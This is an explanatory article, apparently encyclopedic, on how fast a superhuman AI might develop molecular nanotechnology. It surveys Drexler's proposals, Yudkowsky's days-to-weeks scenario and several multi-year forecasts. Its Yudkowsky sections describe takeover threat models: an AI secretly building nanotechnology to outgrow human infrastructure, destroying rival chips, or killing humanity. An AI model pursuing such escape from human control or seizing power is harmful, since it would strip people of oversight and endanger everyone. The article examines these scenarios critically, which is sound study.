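# Would an advanced AI quickly develop nanotechnology and other new technologies?

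## What is claimed, and what nanotechnology means here

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of molecular machines to build complex products, including more such machines, to an exact atomic design. Nobody has built such a system. Its advocates have argued since the 1980s that it would transform medicine, computing, manufacturing and war. It has also become the standard example in a dispute about how quickly advanced AI would develop new technologies. Some researchers expect that an AI far more capable than people would soon invent it, along with other technologies that now seem distant. Their estimates range from days to a few years. Others expect these technologies to take decades, however capable the AI is.

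The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gives a typical version of the claim. Cotra pictures a vast population of superhuman AI agents that invent new technologies much faster than people could, including more powerful successors to themselves. "A year or two into this process", Cotra expects technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light. JS Denain and Anson Ho quote this forecast in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

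### The claim in two steps

Denain and Ho find two separate steps in this argument. The first is that once AI does all the work of AI research, it becomes far better than people at research in general. The usual mechanism is a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software and the improved AI then improves it further, on a fixed amount of hardware. The loop ends in superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best people in virtually every kind of intellectual work. The second step is that many such AIs quickly build the distant technologies. If they did so across many fields, the result would be a technology explosion, a large and lasting rise in the rate of technological progress, such as a century's worth in a decade.

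Denain and Ho consider the first step quite plausible but doubt the second, which assumes that a shortage of excellent researchers is the main thing holding such technologies back. That assumption could be false even if AI became as good as Cotra expects. A new technology needs more than research effort, which is the total intellectual work that people and AI put into research, measured in equivalents of human researchers. Someone or something must also run experiments, purify materials and build equipment, and some designs may not work. Any of these can become a bottleneck, a step that limits the pace of the whole process however fast the other steps become.

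Suppose a technology would take human researchers twenty years, with ten spent thinking and ten spent waiting for experiments and construction, and no overlap. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still need ten years. To finish in a week, it would also have to eliminate nearly all the waiting, whether by calculating results instead of measuring them, running many experiments at once, or finding a design that needs very few.

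The difficulty of the particular technology also matters. As Denain and Ho note, a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, and this is true for any developer. They complain that hardly anyone has estimated how hard nanotechnology would be for an AI with specified abilities, and they want researchers to do so. Without such estimates, a forecast of an AI's abilities is not enough to predict what it will build.

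### What molecular nanotechnology is

The word "nanotechnology" now usually refers to commercial nanomaterials, such as coatings, fine particles and thin fibres with features measured in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Companies make these by conventional processing, which moves enormous numbers of atoms at once without controlling where each one goes. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler called this approach "bulk technology" and included both flint axes and silicon chips in it. He contrasted it with molecular technology, which would control individual atoms and molecules. A newer and broader name for the goal is atomically precise manufacturing, which means making products in which the position of every atom is specified.

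The central device is the molecular assembler, which guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. Chemists still use this definition, for instance in *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020). The assembler is meant to provide control that a chemist mixing substances in a flask lacks, since the chemist cannot directly control how the molecules tumble and collide. Mixing works well enough for small molecules. It also works for long chains, because a growing chain has only one free end where the next unit can attach. But if a large, lumpy molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface and the chemist wants to replace just one of them, adding another ingredient will seldom replace the right one.

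An assembler would hold the large molecule still, bring a small reactive molecule up against the chosen spot, let the two bond, and then repeat the operation at the next spot. This is mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically holding reactive molecules in chosen positions. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle add in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the assembler could use physical force to supply energy for reactions that would not otherwise happen. Drexler once likened the tool at the end of the arm to a single-shot stapler, loaded with a few atoms that it attaches to the workpiece. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024), he blames a "pointless, toxic controversy" on the mistaken picture of a machine plucking loose atoms from a pile with tiny fingers.

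Heat makes atoms jiggle constantly, so an arm that has to hold its tip steady to within a fraction of an atom's width must be extremely stiff. Diamond is the stiffest material available because carbon atoms are light and bond to one another very strongly, as MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains. Many of the proposed machines would therefore be made of diamondoid, a stiff, strongly bonded, diamond-like material.

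The usual evidence that this kind of nanotechnology could work is the ribosome, a molecular machine found in every living cell. It takes in a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies, producing a protein. Drexler called ribosomes proof that nanomachines can be programmed to build complex molecules. This is hard to dispute, but a ribosome only adds amino acids to the end of a chain, which then folds into a soft object, whereas an assembler would attach many kinds of molecule anywhere on a rigid solid. Drexler himself pointed out that no cell makes diamond fibre. His explanation is that evolution proceeds by small changes and could never shut life down to replace its protein machinery. That is a reasonable answer to the objection that nature would have made assemblers if they were possible, but the ribosome is still evidence only for programmable machines made of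 protein and RNA, and the case for diamondoid ones has to be made separately.

Self-replication, in which a machine makes working copies of itself, matters because molecular machines are so small. In a passage of *Engines of Creation* that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, Drexler estimated that an assembler might handle about a million atoms or molecules a second, the pace of a fast enzyme. At that rate, a single assembler would need more than a trillion years to build a kilogram of carbon. But an assembler made of a billion atoms could copy itself in 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). If every copy did the same, there would be 2ⁿ assemblers after *n* rounds. Fifty-six rounds would take less than sixteen hours and produce more than a kilogram of assemblers.

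This calculation assumes unlimited raw material and energy, perfect cooling and no errors, so it gives an upper limit for this design rather than a forecast. The first working replicator gets so much attention because, with doubling this fast, its size hardly affects when the first tonne is produced. The same logic applied to ordinary machinery leads to what forecasters call an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows at an accelerating rate once robots and factories can build more robots and factories.

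### From Feynman to grey goo

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk published as Feynman (1960), *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. He imagined a person working levers that drive mechanical hands a quarter of normal size. Those hands would make another set a quarter of their own size, and so on, until a billion tiny factories were drilling and stamping parts in parallel. He thought people might eventually arrange atoms one by one, and he saw nothing in the principles of physics against it. He also saw that each reduction in size would require more accurate tools, and that very small parts would stick together. The talk had little effect at the time. The scientific literature almost never mentioned it before the 1980s, according to Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists, and the nanotechnology initiative*. Feynman did not use the word "nanotechnology" in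 the talk. The Japanese scientist Norio Taniguchi introduced it in 1974 for the processing of materials by one atom or one molecule, according to *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*.

Drexler's *Molecular Engineering* (1981) starts with molecules that living things already make, rather than with large mechanical hands that make smaller ones, as Feynman had proposed. People would learn to design proteins, then use them to build machinery that can position reactive groups of atoms. *Engines of Creation* (1986) extended the plan to protein machines that would build tougher machines, including assemblers able to make almost anything that natural law allows. Freitas and Merkle note that Drexler was more careful elsewhere in the book, where he wrote that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. He expected the results to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, or by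 2036 at the latest.

Protein design turned out to be much harder than the plan needed it to be. Drexler says progress was disappointing for forty years, until deep learning, the method behind today's AI, made it possible to predict and design protein structures. He still describes a long series of developments between designed proteins and the final goal, including several generations of materials and devices.

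Drexler made the technical case in 1992 in *Nanosystems*, the best-known work of exploratory engineering, which means using known physics to work out what could be built with tools that do not yet exist. The book replaced his earlier swarms of tiny replicators with a desktop factory, in which molecular machines make small parts and pass them to larger machines for assembly. According to Freitas and Merkle, the factory would make a product of about a kilogram in about an hour.

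By then the earlier picture had spread to films and novels. *Engines of Creation* had introduced the term "grey goo" for what might follow if self-replicating assemblers ran out of control and consumed the living world. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) attributed the scare to a misreading, arguing that sensibly designed replicators would need specially prepared materials and that there was no need to build tiny replicators at all. This is fair to the 1992 design but a little generous to the 1986 book, which warned that a policy of waiting to see might "perhaps end life on Earth".

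The scare also affected research. The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, and Drexler recounts that the organisers, who worked on things like particles and coatings, excluded molecular manufacturing from it. Meanwhile, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in public that assemblers were impossible. Drexler was involved in this dispute, so his account of the motives deserves some caution. It is clear, though, that the funding went to nanomaterials and that the word "nanotechnology" came to refer to them.

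### Why it became the standard example

In 1986 Drexler predicted that better computer-aided design would speed the development of molecular tools, and that assemblers would in turn make computers far smaller and faster. The proposal also appeals to people who think about advanced AI because the obstacle looks intellectual. The relevant physics is familiar, analysis has already been published, and most of what seems to be missing is design work, which a superhuman researcher would supply. Drexler shares this view and expects AI to determine how fast the technology develops. Others dispute it because it treats experiment and construction as minor.

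A second reason is self-replication. On this view, an AI with no factories of its own would need only one small working system to command a great deal of physical production. That is why nanotechnology comes up so often in discussions of whether AI could take power from people, a possibility that Denain and Ho list among the reasons to study the question. But Drexler now calls nanotechnology secondary for most purposes, since more mundane advances in robotics, production capacity and automated research would have broadly similar implications.

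### What "developed" can mean

Estimates of how soon an AI would "develop" nanotechnology are hard to compare, because the word covers four different achievements.

The least demanding of the four is a design on paper. Designs in a loose sense have existed since 1992, although nobody has a complete one together with the sequence of tools needed to make it. A design is also the only one of the four that an AI might produce by thought and calculation alone. A laboratory demonstration is more demanding because a real device must carry out the essential operation, even if it does so slowly and only a few times. In partial demonstrations, chemists have made molecular machines that join small units into chains, and by 2026 experimenters had built very small carbon structures by mechanosynthesis. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* describes the work on chains as practically still at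 the proof-of-concept stage.

A working self-replicating system is much further off. Such a system, whether a single machine or a desktop factory, must make and assemble all of its own parts, and nobody has one at the molecular scale except in living things. Making a few bonds successfully is weak evidence that one is near. An assembler of a billion atoms, built with one mistake per million placements, would contain a thousand mistakes. Mass production means output by the tonne, which also requires raw materials, energy, sites, and the consent of whoever controls them.

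Two people can therefore agree about every fact and still give dates years apart, if one means a laboratory demonstration and the other means factories. Drexler's estimate of ten to fifty years referred to worldwide effects. Cotra does not specify which achievement the "year or two" refers to. The starting point varies too. Cotra counts from when a vast population of superhuman agents appears, whereas other forecasters count from when AI research becomes fully automatic, which could be much earlier.

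### Three views

The table sorts the main positions by the expected time between the arrival of AI far better than people at research and the first powerful nanotechnology. Cotra's forecast belongs in the middle row. The positions differ mainly over the second step of the claim, and someone who fully accepts the first step can hold any of the three.

| Expected time | What limits progress |
|---|---|
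| Days to weeks | Mainly thought. A superintelligence would calculate most of what people would have to test, and could begin with equipment that already exists. |
| A few years | Thought at first, then experiments and construction. A huge AI workforce would speed these up greatly but could not skip them. |
| Decades | Physical work and institutions. Experiments, factories, regulation and adoption would stay slow even with unlimited intelligence. |

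## The view that it would take days or weeks

The best-known advocate of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who has argued for two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He defended the view that development would be fast in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which he circulated in draft in June 2006 (*Two draft papers*, 2006) and published as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

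Yudkowsky thought that people underrate superintelligence because they picture a human genius, who might patent inventions or do well on the stock market. He suggested also comparing civilisations from different eras, though he called every such comparison unreliable. In that comparison, an AI would quickly invent what people might otherwise take a century or a millennium to achieve, and his first example was molecular nanotechnology.

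### The scenario

Yudkowsky argued that human hands would seem almost motionless to a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours. He compared its position to that of a human civilisation sealed in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. The people in the box would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest route to faster arms. The fast mind would likewise want what he called "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the world on a large scale and at its own speed. Nanotechnology fits this description because molecular machines work very fast and could copy themselves using atoms, which are a ready supply of identical parts.

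In this scenario, the AI designs proteins that do particular jobs and gets people to make them. It uses this protein machinery to build better machines, and uses those to build still better ones, until it has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that this would take "imaginably, on the order of a week". That estimate assumes the AI can already design the proteins, so it excludes the time the AI takes to become that capable.

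He presented this as only one route he could imagine, and wrote that he did not know the shortest one because, unlike the AI, he did not have eons to think about it. He also warned that each added detail makes a story less probable, even though readers tend to find detailed stories more convincing.

### What has to be true

For the work to take a week, or anything close to it, five things have to be true:

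- Machines much better than those in living cells are possible.
- Some path leads to them from the biology that laboratories can already use.
- An AI could find the path mostly by thinking.
- The path includes few steps that require action in the physical world.
- Each of those steps is quick.

Yudkowsky has offered an argument for each of these. The fullest versions are in the large set of online resources that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book he wrote with Nate Soares. The communications team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, assembled these resources.

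In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that tiny self-replicating machines already exist. An algal cell is a solar-powered factory a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and many strains double in number in less than a day. They treat such cells as a minimum for what engineering could achieve, because evolution is a slow and restricted designer. A new mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by 3 per cent, which is a lot, has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population instead of dying out. In a population of 100,000, the spread takes 768 generations on average.

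Evolution also has trouble with improvements that need several changes at once. If a useful design requires five genes, and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. The nerve to a giraffe's larynx, for example, runs from the brain down the neck, loops around the main artery from the heart, and runs back up. The same route was short and direct in fish, and no single mutation would reroute it. A human engineer would move the nerve, and could also choose stronger materials than protein, such as diamond.

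This is a good reason to expect that better machines of some kind are possible. It is much weaker evidence that any particular machine is possible, because a design can fail for reasons unrelated to how evolution works.

The proposed path starts with the ribosome, which can be programmed to build proteins that someone has designed. Proteins can also make other materials. They organise calcium and phosphorus into bone, for example, and produce the lignin that stiffens wood. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that proteins could almost certainly form tiny arms that manipulate individual atoms, and that these arms could make tools from stronger materials. They think such arms did not evolve because they are useless until complete.

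Bone and wood show that proteins can produce strong materials, but neither grows by means of an arm that puts single atoms in chosen places. If Drexler is right that several generations of machines lie between designed proteins and the final goal, the AI would have to design, make and correct each generation before it could rely on the next.

### Learning more from less data

Most scientists would expect to find such a path by experiment. Yudkowsky's best-known argument that an AI could find one mostly by thinking is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), which became an animated film in 2024.

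The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people like Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to flicker. Every second, one star becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People record the changes as ones and zeros, and after about a month and a half they have a grid of 32 × 512 × 256 bits, or half a megabyte. Then the flickering stops for ten years, until a second grid arrives. The grids turn out to be successive frames of a video from a universe with different physics, including two extra dimensions. People have a decade to study each frame, so they learn a lot from only a few. They have to revise their equations after the third frame, but they predict the fifth almost exactly.

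Much later they discover that the senders are rather dim aliens, and that the human universe is a simulation on an alien computer. The humans secretly learn the aliens' science and build the local equivalent of nanotechnology by the route Yudkowsky described in the 2008 chapter. This takes the humans half a billion years, but only three days pass for the aliens, who never suspect anything. The story puts the reader in the position of the superintelligence.

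Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein fell far short of using his data efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

The claim rests on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal in which a reasoner starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and adjusts the weights after each observation. One bit of data, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so *n* bits can narrow the possibilities by a factor of 2ⁿ at most. Twenty bits could single out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. Four million bits could single out one from a number of hypotheses that has more than a million digits, although the frames in the story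 are very repetitive and so contain less information than their length suggests. This limit on what anyone can learn from a given amount of data is far beyond what scientists achieve. Yudkowsky repeated this point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone.

The mathematics is correct, but it gives only an upper limit. Solomonoff induction needs infinite computing power, and Yudkowsky said he would bet against even a superintelligence coming remotely close to the limit. The data must also be relevant to the question because, as he acknowledged, a bit carries no information about something it isn't correlated with. If nobody has measured how a certain protein behaves against a diamond surface, an AI must either calculate the answer from known physics or have someone measure it.

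Thinking of a theory is also different from knowing that it is true. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory. Unlike a physicist, who can keep two theories in mind for years, an engineer has to find out which is correct or build something that works either way.

The humans in the story still rely on experiments, but they read about them in a handful of the aliens' physics papers and learn more from them than the aliens did. This is a more realistic picture of what an AI would do than working without experiments, since it would start with the whole scientific literature. Yudkowsky can also point to AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures from their sequences. Critics had once told him that even a superintelligence might be unable to solve that problem.

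*AGI Ruin* also argues that developers could not train an AI to build nanotechnology by letting it fail a million times, because the attempts would cost too much. The AI would have to reason well beyond anything it had practised. The scenario depends on this ability, which Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently powerful AI to have.

### What faster thinking buys

The scenario also depends on how much thinking an AI can do in a day. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another of the online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares explain their figure of 10,000 times human speed. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times, so the transistor is about ten million times faster. They then suppose that reproducing the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 sequential transistor operations, which leaves a factor of 10,000.

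Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter used a speedup factor of a million, based on physical limits rather than existing chips. Nerve signals travel at no more than 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse uses more than a million times the minimum energy that physics requires. The table converts real time into thinking time at both speeds.

| Real time | Thinking time at 10,000 times human speed | Thinking time at 1,000,000 times human speed |
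|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 years | 114 years |
| 1 day | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| 3 days | 82 years | 8,200 years |
| 1 week | 192 years | 19,200 years |

An AI running at 10,000 times human speed could do about 27 years of thinking in a day, something like a scientist's whole career.

These figures show what might be physically possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not predicting how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would need. An AI running on fast chips does not necessarily think fast. In the online discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one contributor calculated that special-purpose chips might run an AI one or two million times faster than a brain, but that this would take about 2,400 times as much hardware as people then believed was running each copy of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. An AI developer with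 a fixed supply of chips might therefore have to choose between running a few very fast AIs and running many slower ones.

Thinking faster shortens only the time spent thinking. If a technology would need ten years of human thought and ten years of waiting, an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human would finish the thinking in about nine hours, but the waiting would still take ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, where they compare it to a shopping trip in which someone spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and twelve minutes, which is only two and a half times faster.

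Thinking faster makes the waiting more useful. An AI waiting three days for a delivery could spend the equivalent of 82 years studying its last result and planning the next test. It would probably choose much better tests than a human team with a weekend to think.

But the scenario requires an AI that thinks better than people as well as faster, because extra time helps only a mind that is good enough to use it. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky quoted the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever have a human insight.

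### Few steps, each of them quick

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could use its extra thought to spend less time waiting for experiments. It might notice that old measurements already answer its question, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many rough tests at once instead of one careful test, or combine several experiments and accept that their results will be hard to separate. It could build equipment that does the experiments faster. It could also skip the tests by designing a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is correct.

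People already do some of this when experiments are expensive. Software engineers constantly try things out because they lose little when a program fails. Engineers who build space probes spend years getting the design right and include general-purpose instruments that they can redirect from Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite general relativity. Astronomers first tested it on new data during an eclipse in 1919, more than three years after Einstein completed it. But the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so a careful reasoner did not need the eclipse to accept it.

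Their other example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using better methods and equipment.

These examples show that clever people can shorten a research programme a good deal, but they give less support to the idea of finishing one in a week. The genome project still took thirteen years, and its two fast years came after eleven slower ones. Einstein could use Mercury's orbit because astronomers had already measured it for other reasons. How quickly an AI could develop nanotechnology depends a lot on whether the useful measurements exist yet.

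A week also leaves room for very few slow steps. If making a batch of proteins takes three days, an AI could try only two batches in succession. Ten successive batches would take a month and a hundred would take ten months, however fast the AI thought. Running tests in parallel helps only when the AI can plan each test without the results of the others.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI would need human-speed steps only at the start. Molecules interact within trillionths of a second or less, and Drexler's analysis in *Nanosystems* included molecular arms that perform more than a million operations a second. Once an AI had machines like these, it would no longer have to wait for people. Yudkowsky and Soares say that replicators like those Drexler described could double in number every hour. At that rate, a single billion-atom assembler could multiply into more than a kilogram of assemblers in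 fifty-six doublings, or a little over two days.

But those speeds are for the finished technology. The first machines would be soft, made of protein, and would probably work more like kinesin, a natural protein that carries cargo inside cells. Kinesin takes up to 200 steps a second, which is thousands of times slower than Drexler's arms. The estimate of a week also assumes that almost everything works the first time. If the early machines failed, the AI would have to find out why.

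Yudkowsky would reply that the AI does not depend on this particular route. He compared it to a hacker who combines several minor flaws to gain full control of a computer, and who tries another flaw when one has been fixed. If each of the five conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. Alternative routes would raise the chance that some route succeeds, but not by much if the doubt is about how long experiments take. A different route to nanotechnology would still need measurements and prototypes, so if these are slow, most of the alternatives will be slow as well.

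### What changed between 2008 and 2025

Yudkowsky was once less cautious in his forecasts about nanotechnology. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky claimed it would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari also points out that someone with a record of failed warnings can still be right. The failed forecast is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates, but it has little bearing on his arguments about evolution or data.

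In 2022, Yudkowsky described much the same route in *AGI Ruin*, but more confidently. He had presented it in the 2008 chapter as one possibility he could imagine, but now wrote that a sufficiently powerful AI "will not find it difficult" to outgrow its need for human infrastructure. He called the nanotechnology story his "lower-bound model" of how such an AI would kill everyone, meaning that a real one would do at least as well. This version introduced "diamondoid bacteria", tiny replicators powered by sunlight. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay that draws on advice from an experimental physicist, criticizes this idea.

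In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also used nanotechnology to gauge an AI's capabilities. He counted an AI as dangerous if, among other things, it was smart enough to build a nanosystem. To show how much power an AI would need to stop every rival project, he gave the example of nanomachines that destroy all the world's advanced AI chips. He said he did not want anyone to do this and meant it only as a rough indication of scale.

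The 2025 book relies on nanotechnology much less. Yudkowsky and Soares still discuss in chapter six whether they are imagining impossible technology, but they moved the detailed case for nanotechnology to the online resources. There they write that their guess about it "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book". The book's second part is a story about an AI called Sable, which they deliberately gave no general ability to build things with atomic precision. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* and The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* both describe a plot in which the AI attacks humanity with an engineered disease.

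The estimate of thinking speed also fell, from a million times human speed to "at least 10,000", mainly because Yudkowsky and Soares were now describing computers that already existed. They no longer say that nanotechnology would take a week, only that they do not expect the experiments and tests to take "all that long", which could mean days or months.

They still make this forecast, however. They still describe nanotechnology as mostly a problem that an AI could solve by thinking, and they say that the most likely result of building a superintelligence is that it invents something at least as powerful, "and then humanity just loses". But they no longer need to persuade readers of this, because they now argue that a superintelligence could win without such technology.

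## The view that it would take a few years

Other researchers agree that AI will far surpass people at research, but they doubt that it could replace most experiments with thought. They picture an enormous AI workforce that chooses its experiments well, runs many at once and eventually has robots carry them out. Such a workforce might make decades of progress in a few years, though not in a week.

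### Four forecasts

The most detailed argument is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse. The paper concludes that AI will more likely than not bring about at least a century's technological progress in a decade. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower forecast, mainly about biology and medicine, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Ajeya Cotra described a timetable in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the fourth forecast, *AI 2027*, in 2025 as a story with two endings.

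| Forecast | Starting point | Expected pace | Technologies named |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI does as much research as all human researchers | A century or more of progress in a decade | Nanotechnology, new bioweapons, drone swarms, skilled robots |
| Amodei | Millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years | Cures for most diseases, a lifespan of 150; mind uploading probably later |
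| Cotra, in the 80,000 Hours interview | AI beats the best experts at all computer-based work, probably in the early 2030s | Robots that can build more AI within a year or two; a good chance of "10,000 years of progress" by 2050 | Robots and chip factories first; nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft after intermediate stages |
| AI 2027 | Superintelligence in 2028 | Decades of progress in a year or two | Mass-produced robots in 2028; fusion power, quantum computers and many cures in 2029 |

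The starting points vary as much as the periods. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei thought AI of the kind he describes could arrive within one or two years. The online version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI will match human researchers within the next two decades. Kokotajlo and colleagues give 2027 as their rough median for AI overtaking people at everything, but think that year's events could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower.

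The agreement among these four forecasts is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because the forecasters read one another's work, so the arguments matter more than the number of people making them. Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to MacAskill and Moorhouse on the growth of robot factories and say they basically agree with them. Cotra recommends work from the same research group.

Amodei bases his argument on how biology has advanced. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could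 be used as a general gene-editing tool. Amodei thinks that hundreds of such discoveries could be made by someone clever enough to see the connection, and that most do not depend on one another, so a large workforce could pursue many at once.

CRISPR is a good example of a discovery that was delayed by the lack of an idea. It is harder to tell how typical CRISPR is, because people notice a missed connection once someone has made it, but they have no similar story to tell about a discovery that still needs a better instrument.

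Amodei expects a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one because cells and animals grow at their own speed, and because scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. He is "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which averages at least 100 years per year. These views are consistent if the obstacle is a fixed delay at the start. Several rounds of experiments and equipment design would have to come first, however many projects ran side by side. A huge number of results could then arrive together.

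Cotra relies more on economic history. By rough estimates, the economy grew by about 0.1 per cent a year in 3000 BC, compared with about 2 per cent a year in the richest countries today. One explanation is a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. AI and robots that could do all the work of making more AI and robots would restart this loop, and they could multiply much faster than people do. Cotra acknowledges that the sceptics distrust growth figures for the distant past. The history is a good reason not to treat 2 per cent as a fixed limit, but it does not show how fast any particular technology would arrive.

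Kokotajlo and colleagues include physical delays in their story. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of an AI think at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to the work of 15 million people. They speed up progress in AI algorithms only about fiftyfold, because they run short of computing hardware for experiments. In 2028 superhuman AIs design robots very quickly, but someone still has to buy, assemble and move the equipment. The AIs convert car factories about five times faster than the United States converted its factories in the Second World War. New medicines pass through the American drug regulator at an unprecedented "but still excruciatingly slow" speed.

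*My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates obstacles to better AI, such as a shortage of computing hardware, from obstacles to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. *AI 2027* mainly disputes the obstacles to better AI, but it also predicts that the obstacles to automation will be overcome quickly. *Introducing AI 2027* says AI would have automated most of the economy by about 2029.

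### How research effort becomes progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse go further than the other three by calculating how much progress a given amount of research would produce. They use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

g = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort and *A* is the current level of technology. Economists usually measure *A* by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The constant α sets the scale. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

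λ covers duplication. Researchers who work at the same time sometimes make the same discovery, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, which means that a hundred times as many researchers make progress about 32 times faster.

β covers the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. People generally make the easy discoveries first, so each later advance takes more work. With β at 2.4, every doubling of the technology level makes the same research effort about five times less productive.

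These values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept advancing at roughly the same rate. In the equation, progress is steady when research effort grows just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The steady rate is λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort normally grows by 4 per cent a year, so technology grows by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. They define a century of progress as a hundred years at this rate, which multiplies the level of technology by about three and a half.

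### Why a century in a decade takes 600 times the effort

To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology has to advance ten times faster than normal. Effort must jump about 21.5-fold at the start, rather than tenfold, because some of it is duplicated. With duplication, the rate of progress scales with effort to the power 0.75, and 21.5 to that power is about 10.

Ideas then also get harder to find ten times faster than before. To keep up, research effort must grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent, which multiplies it by 29 over the decade. Combined with the initial 21.5-fold jump, this is an increase of about 620 times. Without that jump, effort would have to roughly double every year, an increase of about 1,000 times in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore put the required increase at 600 times or more.

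Human researchers could never multiply that fast, but AI might. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, AI research effort was already growing about 25-fold a year, because each copy of an AI was becoming ten times cheaper to run and the available hardware was growing two and a half times. They project two possible decades, both starting when AI research effort equals that of people:

- In the conservative scenario, a shortage of electrical power has stopped the growth of training runs, and there is no software feedback loop. The efficiency of algorithms improves 2.5-fold a year and the hardware for running AI doubles every year. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.
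- In the aggressive scenario, training runs keep growing and the feedback loop does occur. Research effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold in a decade.

With the conservative figures, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that technology would reach about 50 times its starting level, or more than 300 years of progress. This matches a calculation that updates the technology level once a year. Treating growth as continuous gives about 280 years instead, and raises the increase in effort needed for a century of progress in a decade from about 1,000-fold to about 2,700-fold. Neither change matters much, because the projected increase in effort is ten-million-fold.

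However, progress starts slowly. In the continuous version of the conservative scenario, the first year brings less than two years' worth of progress, and the first three years bring about 21. The first century's worth takes five and a half years, and the next 180 years' worth takes the remaining four and a half. Even in the aggressive scenario, the first year brings only about four years' worth. The start is slow partly because the decade begins when AI only matches human researchers, whereas Yudkowsky starts from an AI that is already superintelligent.

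### Stronger diminishing returns

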